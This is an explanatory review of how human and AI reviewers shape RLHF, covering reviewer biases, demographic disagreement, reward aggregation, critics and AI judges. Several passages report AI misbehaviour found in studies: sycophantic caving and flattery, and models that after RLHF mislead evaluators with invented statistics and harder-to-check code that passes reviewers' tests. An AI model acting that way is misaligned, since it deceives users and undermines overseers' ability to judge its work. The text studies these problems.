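Reviewers' overall impression of a response can also affect how they judge its facts. In that experiment, the researchers sometimes showed a response that belonged to a different prompt. Crowd workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they marked it as factually wrong more often than usual, even though its facts were no less accurate. They may have decided that the response was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

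An error checklist can make reviewers pay more attention to mistakes. Overall scores from people who had just checked responses for specific errors reflected those errors more closely than scores from people who hadn't seen the list. This somewhat supports OpenAI's decision to have InstructGPT's contractors answer yes-or-no questions about each response before ranking it. But even with a checklist, reviewers can't lower a score for an error they don't find.

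There is less evidence about the later stages of training. For responses of similar quality, Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command, which was fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF. The two models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They didn't test whether a reward model learns to prefer confident responses.

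### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is difficult to measure because a user who states an opinion is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues therefore tested five chat models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on cases where agreeing with the user was clearly a mistake. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%. The models also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, although they named the right poet when asked directly.

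To find out whether reviewers had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. For each feature, it recorded 1 if the first response had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were equal. The researchers then fitted a formula similar to the Bradley–Terry model:

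P(first response preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is one of GPT-4's answers, and each α is a weight for how much that feature affects reviewers' choices when everything else stays the same. The formula predicted 71.3% of new choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, but reviewers also rewarded truthfulness.

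As Sharma and colleagues optimised responses more strongly for the reward from Claude 2's reward model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They also made a less sycophantic version of the reward model by adding to its prompt a conversation in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. Using this version to pick the best of several responses gave more truthful results. The ordinary reward model therefore had some ability to recognise truthful responses that it didn't fully apply without the changed prompt.

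Newer studies suggest that reviewers' preference for agreement may be weaker and less uniform than these results suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the Anthropic data and a third collection, considering whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper also describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred responses across four datasets. In another of their studies, people sometimes preferred and trusted sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

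In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people chose the sycophantic response only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. A company that replaces reviewers with AI judges could therefore make sycophancy worse. The reward models favoured sycophancy about as often as people did, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. So a reward model can match people's overall rate without having learned when people welcome agreement.

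Some of the flattery in this experiment was very crude. One reply to a question about the benefits of exercise praised the user's "insightful question" and said little else. People who reject this may still fall for a subtler response that presents only the evidence on the user's side. The judges were also reading responses to someone else's opinion, not their own.

A contractor may find it tiresome when a response praises a user's courage, but users who rate their own conversations may enjoy the praise and click thumbs up. This may have mattered in the 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs ratings and soon withdrew because it was too eager to please. OpenAI could say only that the ratings had probably contributed to the problem, not how much.

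OpenAI now tells Project Lily's contractors to mark down flattery, but it hasn't reported how much this changes the model. Better grading may not be enough to prevent flattery. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three families of open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. Much of it was already present after pretraining and SFT, and training on preferences often had little or no effect on most of the tests. In two of the three families, the preference data were about as sycophantic on average as the SFT data. But there was much more SFT data, and in every family the four most sycophantic datasets were SFT datasets.

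This makes reviewers a less likely source of sycophancy in those models, but it doesn't rule them out for others. A company that adds ratings from millions of users to its rewards is training on a different signal. The lesson from *Don't Blame The Preferences* is that developers should check both their demonstrations and their comparisons for sycophancy. Otherwise, the model may keep relearning flattery from its demonstrations while reviewers spend months marking it down.

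### Errors that reviewers cannot see

Reviewers can prefer a wrong response without any bias towards its style, simply because they don't notice the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such errors harder to find. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Questions about a long text.** The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
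- **Programming problems.** The model wrote a program in Python. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

The reviewers judged responses to 250 questions for each task, from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct decisions. For the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests.

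| | Questions, judgements of similar arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in responses that reviewers accepted | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Reviewers' decisions that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong responses that reviewers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

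The models' actual accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. With the first reward model, reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time after reinforcement learning, which is worse than chance.

The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, which convinced a reviewer. The model's incorrect programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. They also passed the reviewers' own tests more often, although the model had never seen those tests. After training, one program passed every test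 the reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the reviewer's first test.

Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Reviewers didn't put in less effort after the model's reinforcement learning. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after it, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The result also didn't depend on a few gullible people, since 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes afterwards. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often, so the harm came from what was rewarded rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

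The most obvious objection to the design is the three-minute time limit. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Reviewers therefore had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and they might have caught many more errors with more time. However, the people whose judgements trained the first reward model had no time limit, and that model still led to misleading arguments. Removing the limit might make the final evaluation more reliable without fixing the reward.

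The training reward also helps explain the programming result. Wen and colleagues trained the model to pass two easy tests, so it got better at passing the kind of test that reviewers mostly wrote. The researchers chose this reward because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Its correlation with reviewers' decisions was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different reviewers, so it was a reasonable substitute. But it wasn't a reward model learned from people, and only ten students judged the programs.

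Both chat models had about 7 billion parameters, and the rewards barely made them more accurate. RLHF on a stronger model might improve its answers enough to outweigh the extra persuasiveness, but a stronger model could also make errors that are even harder to notice. The experiment shows that people's approval can rise while accuracy stays the same, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

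The problem occurred even though all the reviewers had relevant experience. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity, but their method was little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad programs. Wen and colleagues recommend more work on helping reviewers, for example with critiques written by other models. For tasks like these two, a company can avoid part of the problem by rewarding verified answers instead of reviewers' approval.

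### The order of responses and the state of the reviewer

Some influences on reviewers have nothing to do with the responses. A tired reviewer may choose whichever response appears on the left. Suppose 10% of choices happen this way, and reviewers would otherwise prefer response A 80% of the time. A then gets 82% of the choices if it always appears on the left and 72% if it always appears on the right. If the company randomises the order, A gets 77% on average, whichever side reviewers favour. Randomising turns a systematic bias into random error, which the company can reduce by collecting more comparisons. This is particularly important when comparing two models, since always putting the new one on the left could make it look better than it is. Reversing the order hardly changed the similarity ratings described in the previous section, but it may have a larger effect on which response reviewers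 choose as better.

Randomising the order of responses can't remove a bias that affects how reviewers read both of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that reviewers under prolonged stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and strong validation and delay practical advice. If many reviewers work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and comparing reviewers wouldn't reveal the change.

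This is a hypothesis, and the paper gives no direct evidence that it has happened in RLHF. Its evidence of stress comes mainly from content moderation, where workers have seen large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support. Reviewers of chat responses may work for the same suppliers or read distressing conversations, but it isn't known how often they do or whether it changes their choices.

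Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. For groups of n reviewers whose judgements have a correlation of ρ within the group, the number of independent reviewers who would give the same precision is:

total reviewers / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 reviewers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of independent reviewers is only about 48. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure accurately but doesn't increase it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as an illustration, since nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF reviewers.

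They propose an audit to test the idea. If the idea is right, reviewers should increasingly prefer validating responses as they see more distressing material, and the effect should be strongest for prompts about distress or loneliness. If preferences stay stable after accounting for changes in topics, models and guidelines, the idea becomes less likely. Outsiders can test chat models for the predicted style, but finding it wouldn't confirm the idea, because a company might have trained its model to be comforting on purpose. The audit needs records of what each reviewer saw and when, which only companies have. A company could also randomly assign reviewers to begin a shift with distressing or neutral conversations, then give everyone the same pairs of responses and see whether the two groups choose differently.

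## Whose judgement the reviewers represent

Even if a company removed every mistake from its reviewers' judgements, the model would still learn the preferences of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that, for InstructGPT, these people were mostly OpenAI's contractors and researchers. OpenAI's customers also had some influence through their prompts, and most of them had been admitted from a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

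Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered an anonymous survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents, and Americans 17%. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. These percentages are rough, since 22% is only about four people and the contractors who didn't answer may have differed.

The survey also doesn't show whose views the rankings reflected. OpenAI selected contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers, so a Bangladeshi contractor's rankings may have reflected the researchers' views more than those of other Bangladeshis.

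### When different people do the judging

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues tested how much it matters who rates the responses in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries and asked each to hold six conversations with chat models: two on any subject, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial. In each conversation, up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what made a response good.

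The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. Compared with their overall ranks, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. These were among the largest shifts, and even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings, so some of the regional differences may be chance. People in different places also chose somewhat different topics. Kirk and colleagues found better evidence of real disagreement in nearly identical prompts, where people's preferences still differed. In one set of these prompts, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

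They also simulated what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They drew samples of US participants, let each sample pick its highest-rated model, and checked how other participants had rated it. The models picked by samples of 100 men tended to suit US participants less well than those picked by representative samples of 100 people. The models picked by samples of 100 white participants suited the population as a whole slightly better than those picked by representative samples, but suited non-white participants less well.

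No model was most people's favourite. The most popular one in the US had a 45% chance of getting the top rating when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if participants had chosen at random.

For one part of *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the US each rate the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 people for careless work, which left 104 verdicts on each conversation instead of the usual three to five. About 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

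Among ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed most with one another by a standard measure of reliability, but White raters agreed most by the share who gave the most popular answer. Agreement within a group doesn't show that the group disagrees with others. *GRASP* (2023) therefore compares agreement within groups with agreement between them, and tests whether the difference could be due to chance. It found systematic disagreements in two datasets, including between groups defined by a combination of characteristics.

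Other studies also suggest that looking at one characteristic at a time can be misleading. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) found no clear effect of ethnicity alone on safety ratings. But White and South Asian women rated more conversations unsafe than men of the same ethnicity did, while women in a separate Asian category rated fewer unsafe than the men in that category. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) examined how often Americans called two responses equal. Age and politics had largely separate effects, but 41% of the variation across groups defined by age and ethnicity came from the particular combination of the two.

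### Differences within a group

A difference between two groups may be little help in predicting what any one member prefers. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men prefer response A, and a company asks equal numbers of each. The 10-point gap could decide which response wins, but it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in individual choices. The other 99% comes from differences among people of the same gender, or from people who would answer differently on another day.

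In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues added demographic information to a model that predicts each person's toxicity ratings, but its predictions did not improve significantly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that language models usually predicted a person's ratings better when given an identifier that let them learn from that person's earlier ratings than when given a demographic description. So a company can recruit a demographically balanced team and still miss many of its users' opinions.

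Opinion also varies widely within countries. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers prepared three of the responses, two expressing opposite values and one balanced. Some sets contrasted religious and traditional values with secular ones, and others contrasted economic and physical security with self-expression. The fourth response was the one Meta's Llama 3.3 normally gave.

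In every country, most people's choices averaged near the balanced position, but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Some of this spread must be noise, because each participant saw only about seven prompts for each contrast. Someone choosing at random would typically end up about 0.15 from the middle of the 0-to-1 scale.

The survey also compared people with 21 chat models. In English, nearly all the models' average responses fell on the secular and self-expressive side, which included only 41% of the participants. The researchers averaged each model over all the prompts, so its score would vary less than a person's, but this doesn't explain why nearly all the models were on the same side.

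### Opinions that no response expresses

If the models all tend to give the same kind of response, reviewers may never see the one they would have preferred. Sets of four ordinary responses from one model included a traditional response only 15% of the time on average, and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. Even with a perfectly representative sample of reviewers, a company might not learn that many of them wanted a different kind of response.

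Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking the model to write all four responses at once and to make them represent diverse values, which raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. They then trained models on judgements from GPT-4o, which acted as a reviewer who always preferred a particular value. Fine-tuning hardly changed the model's values when it used ordinary responses, even from 21 different models. With the more varied responses, the fine-tuned model expressed the chosen value better than the original in about 70–90% of comparisons. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows that training can teach a model such a preference, but not how much real users would like the new responses.

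The team used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least 10 people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. They mostly can't do this with InstructGPT's data, because most of its comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

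### What one reward model does with a split vote

Suppose a user tells a chat model that they are struggling with a loss. Response A offers comfort from religious faith, B is warm but doesn't mention religion, and C is a list of counselling services. Sixty percent of the reviewers rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
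|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most reviewers prefer response A to each of the others, but response B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks responses by this average, which gives the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that reviewers compare every pair equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any reward.

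The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward, so it can't match all three percentages in the table. If C's reward is 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward model then predicts that reviewers will prefer B to A 58% of the time, although only 40% do. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the ideal chat model with a drift penalty of 0.1 would write B about 21 times as often as A.

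The result also depends on C, which nobody ranks first. A gets the highest reward if reviewers compare only A and B, or if they compare A with both B and C but never B with C. The company may therefore affect which opinion prevails just by choosing which responses to show.

Putting B first is defensible if the 40% prefer it much more strongly than the 60% prefer A. The majority is one and a half times as large, so B gives more total satisfaction if the minority's preference is more than one and a half times as strong. That is plausible here, because a grieving atheist might find religious advice upsetting, while many believers would still find B kind. But if religious comfort matters a great deal to believers and the others would find it only slightly irrelevant, A is better on average, even though the rankings would be the same in both cases.

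Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a case where ranking by win rate does harm. A chatbot helps school students apply to college, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point from reading about the grant, and 20% each gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises the average benefit by 1.2 points, but 80% of comparisons favour the response that leaves it out.

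Win rates rank responses by average benefit if people's disagreements act like random noise of the same size for every response. Otherwise, no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a comparison doesn't show how much someone gains or loses from getting one response instead of the other. Asking reviewers how strongly they prefer a response only partly fixes this, since they use the rating scale differently.

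Reviewers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the grief example, if just over a third of A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first. A single contractor would struggle to gain this way without knowing the other reviewers' opinions, but an organised group of users might manage it.

To detect such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model predict a range of rewards for each response, much as in *Diverging Preferences*. They tested this on Anthropic data in which reviewers had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful response, an ordinary reward model gave the harmful response a higher reward than a safe one 25.1% of the time. Using a value near the bottom of the predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while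 accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This worked because the harmful responses got very low rewards under one of the two standards. On questions of religion or politics, the same method could rule out any response that a small group strongly dislikes.

### Three roles for a reviewer

Whether the company should count reviewers' votes at all depends on what it wants them to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Reviewers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

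| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy? | As error, which the designers can correct |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | As error, which a majority vote can reduce |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find this offensive? | As part of the answer, so record the percentages |
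| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the model be able to say this? | As a conflict to settle by a fair rule |

The same data can be read differently depending on which role the raters have. In DICES, the majority of raters disagreed with Google's in-house safety experts on 34% of the 350 conversations. On 30%, the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. If raters are there to extend the experts' judgement, these disagreements are the raters' mistakes. If they are evidence of public opinion, the experts have misjudged what the public accepts. If they have authority, Google should follow their verdict. Even then, a simple majority may be the wrong rule for safety, because a conversation that 45% of raters consider unsafe would still count as safe.

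Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly an extension of the designers' judgement, partly because of how OpenAI screened its contractors. But the instructions asked for responses that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard, so one contractor might have applied OpenAI's policy and another their own conscience. Coyne suggests that unclear roles may partly explain why reviewers often disagree. Nobody has tested this, but a company could do so by randomly splitting its reviewers into two equal groups and giving each group instructions for a different role.

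The role of authority is the hardest to justify, because the company hires the reviewers, writes the questions and can ignore the answers. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and accept their decisions. This comparison holds only if the company agrees in advance to follow the result, and Coyne acknowledges that companies rarely say explicitly that they will. Authority also has to come from a group that fairly represents the public, so a single contractor does not have it.

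Coyne recommends using different roles for different questions. The company may decide its model's tone, experts should check a medicine's dose, a community sample should judge what is offensive, and the public should decide how the model handles political controversy. For the career prompt, contractors could judge flattery by OpenAI's guidelines, while someone who knows about teachers' grants checks whether the grant exists. This would prevent a popular tone from outweighing a factual error. But it costs more, and someone still has to decide how to weigh tone against accuracy.

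### Serving people who disagree

Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that adapt to the preferences of different groups. A company could do this by training a separate reward model for each group. In the grief example, one for believers and one for everyone else would work well. Reward models for different ages or nationalities would work less well, because each of these groups includes both believers and non-believers.

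Splitting the data also leaves less for each reward model. If a company divides 30,000 comparisons equally among 12 groups defined by age and ethnicity, each group's model gets 2,500. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. The company could reduce this problem by having the groups share most of one model, but it would still have to choose the groups and guess which one a user belongs to.

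Another method, called jury learning, predicts how each reviewer would judge a text. The developer then chooses which people or groups make up the jury, and in what proportions. A minority can get more seats than its share of the population, which may be fair when the text mostly affects that minority. Coyne gives jury learning as an example of treating reviewers as having authority, although the developer picks the jury.

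Personalisation fits the model to each user instead of to a group. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses three kinds of information about PRISM's participants: their demographics, a description they wrote of their own values, and a profile of them written by a language model. One participant is a retired man aged 55 to 64 who never married. He wrote about the importance of people working together, a value that a reader couldn't infer from his age or marital status.

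Personalisation needs information that people may not want to give. To choose between the responses about grief, the model would have to know or guess the user's religion. The model also has little data on each person, since even in Community Alignment the median participant made only 67 comparisons. Kirk and colleagues point out that a preference can conflict with the user's interests or with other people's. A user who enjoys flattery might get more of it, and one who wants a model to take their side might get a distorted account of a dispute.

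Many people may not want a model that shares their values. PRISM's participants rated the importance of shared values from 0 to 100, and their ratings averaged 54 but varied widely. The average ratings for factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were between 86 and 89. So personalising a model's tone or level of detail may be less controversial than personalising its opinions.

A company can also ask the public to help write the rules. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project by Anthropic, members of the public helped choose the general principles that a language model then applied to responses. Reviewers, by contrast, usually judge one response at a time under rules that somebody else wrote.

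A public vote still needs a rule for combining votes. Weighting the five countries in Community Alignment by population would give India far more influence than Italy, but weighting them equally would give each Italian far more influence than each Indian. Either rule could also leave a minority in every country worse off, as in Kirk and colleagues' simulation. People may also change their minds after discussing a question together, so a citizens' assembly could produce different principles from a survey of individuals.

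Kirk and colleagues add that participation remains superficial when the people who give feedback don't share in the profits or have any assurance that developers will listen. Coyne warns that a company could advertise public input while keeping control of the important decisions, and then appear less responsible for harm than it is. To guard against this, the company could announce beforehand which decisions the public's answers will settle, and publish its reasons whenever it overrules them.

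## AI help for reviewers, and AI judges in their place

A company can use one model to help people judge a chat model's responses. The helping model can point out flaws and leave the decision to a reviewer. It can also judge most of the responses while people judge the rest, or check responses against criteria that people wrote. These arrangements differ in how much work they save and in how easily the helping model's mistakes affect the chat model's training.

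### A critic that points out flaws

Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that reviewers can miss errors even when they have relevant experience and try hard. A critic is a model that reads a prompt and a response and writes comments on what is wrong with the response. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reported that, in an early test with summaries, people found flaws much more often when they saw a model's critiques.

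*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that critiques computer code. In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted the line and warned that a folder with a similar name could get past the check, as a file in "/safedir_old" would.

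OpenAI trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using bugs that contractors had planted:

1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and writes the comment that a good code reviewer would make about it.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares three critiques written by models with their own comment, and rates whether each one found the bug, missed anything serious or invented a problem.
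4. A reward model learns from these judgements, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to earn more from it.

Contractors can check a critique against the planted bug. When the code had no known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

To measure the effect on reviewers, McAleese and colleagues had contractors review code either alone or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The table gives the results for bugs that people had previously found in ChatGPT's real answers.

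| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and trivial complaints | Preferred to an unaided person's critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher than a person alone | Most | 62.8% |

CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors did. Pairing a person with CriticGPT removed some false alarms but did not make the critiques more complete. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own.

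False alarms are hard to avoid because a critique with more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and an imaginary one. OpenAI could adjust the balance between thoroughness and false alarms without retraining CriticGPT. The model wrote 28 candidate critiques, and a program picked the one with the highest score, which combined its reward with a bonus for each passage it flagged. A larger bonus gave more thorough critiques with more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best chat model, because testing each setting would have meant repeating the whole training process.

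### Better judgement or deference?

An AI critic can find more errors than a reviewer and still make the reviewer less accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 responses contain a serious error. A reviewer working alone misses 10 of these and wrongly marks down 4 good responses, which makes 14 mistakes. A critic flags 16 of the 20 bad responses but also 16 of the 80 good ones. If the reviewer marks down exactly what the critic flags, they miss 4 bad responses and wrongly mark down 16 good ones, which makes 20 mistakes. If they accept the correct warnings and reject 12 of the 16 false ones, they make 8. The benefit depends on whether reviewers check the critic's warnings.

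OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that trainers sometimes defer to the model, mislabeling a response after seeing a problem the model invented, but it does not give a rate.

OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors looked at the response again with the critique beside it, and in 24% of cases they said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor looked at "flawless" responses without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found many real errors, but the gap between the two rates is hard to interpret. The 24% covers only responses that CriticGPT had flagged, so it should be higher than a rate for all "flawless" responses, and some contractors may have believed a false alarm.

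McAleese and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment, which used difficult programming problems with known answers. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either one. Critiques did not significantly help them. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve these problems, and a critic that wrote just one critique couldn't spot the bugs in the failed attempts. So CriticGPT helped contractors write fuller critiques of ordinary code, but it didn't significantly help them choose the right answer on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

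A company could measure deference directly by showing reviewers correct and incorrect critiques of responses whose faults it already knows, then counting how often each kind changes a reviewer's verdict. Good assistance should make reviewers change wrong verdicts much more often than right ones.

OpenAI later built an automatic code reviewer for its own engineers. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, the company accepted somewhat more missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. A contractor who has to read the critic's comments can't stop using it, but might stop checking whether the comments are correct.

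### AI judges for most of the labels

With an AI judge, no person needs to look at most of the responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared reward models trained on people's comparisons with reward models trained on a model's. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Their judge was PaLM 2, a Google language model, and it labelled each pair as follows:

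1. The judge reads the instructions, the prompt and two responses, and writes an explanation of which response is better.
2. The program adds the explanation to the prompt and reads off the probabilities that the judge gives to the answers "1" and "2".
3. The program repeats this with the responses in the opposite order and averages the results.

If the judge gives a response a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the label is the average, 55%. The reward model trains on that percentage, so it learns that the two responses were rated close.

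Human evaluators then judged the finished chat models:

| Task and measure | SFT only | Trained on people's judgements | Trained on AI judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the SFT model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: preferred to the SFT model | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

For summaries and helpful conversation, the differences between human and AI judgements were too small to be statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI judgements cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two gave no improvement over human judgements alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work.

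The judge matched people's choices on 78% of the summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73–77% agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had found among people, and concluded that the judge did well. But Lee and colleagues had kept only comparisons where the original reviewer was highly confident. These are probably easier, so the judge's score is probably too high for a fair comparison. Smaller versions of PaLM 2 agreed with people less often. One matched their choices 73.8% of the time, and the smallest 62.7%.

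### Simulated reviewers who make mistakes

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used AI judges to test training methods cheaply before paying people. The judges therefore had to behave like real reviewers, including being inconsistent. The researchers made 13 simulated reviewers from different models and prompts. As a group, these agreed with the majority view of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), and cost $12 per thousand comparisons instead of $300. To imitate people's inconsistency, the researchers also reversed a random quarter of the judgements used for training.

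The simulation ranked training methods in almost the same order as people did. It was worse at producing a chat model that people liked. The table shows how often crowd workers preferred each model's responses to those of DaVinci003.

| Source of the comparisons used in PPO | Preferred to DaVinci003 |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Simulated reviewers with added mistakes | 43% |
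| None (SFT only) | 44% |

The result for the simulated reviewers is partly due to the mistakes added to their labels. By the rule from the earlier discussion of agreement, randomly reversing a quarter of the labels cuts the information in each to a quarter, so 10,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 2,500 without the added mistakes. GPT-4's labels had no added mistakes, but people still liked the model trained on them less than the one trained on human judgements.

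The simulated reviewers' scores were misleading for the model trained on their own judgements. PPO raised its win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% in their evaluation, but people saw no improvement. When the single GPT-4 prompt was used for both training and testing, more optimisation appeared to keep helping, although models trained and tested on human judgements eventually got worse. A company that uses the same judge for training and testing may therefore miss over-optimisation.

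### Choosing which items go to people

Adding human labels at random may waste them on pairs that a model judges well. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, combining the two sources didn't help, but the benefit may depend on which items people judge. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, tried to predict this:

1. They collected both human and AI judgements for the same pairs.
2. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would do on a chosen test if people labelled some of the pairs and AI labelled the others.
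3. A program then searched for the division with the best predicted result.

For the first step, they created MultiPref, the dataset Zhang and colleagues later used to study disagreement. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowd workers judged each pair of responses, according to *ResponseRank* (2025).

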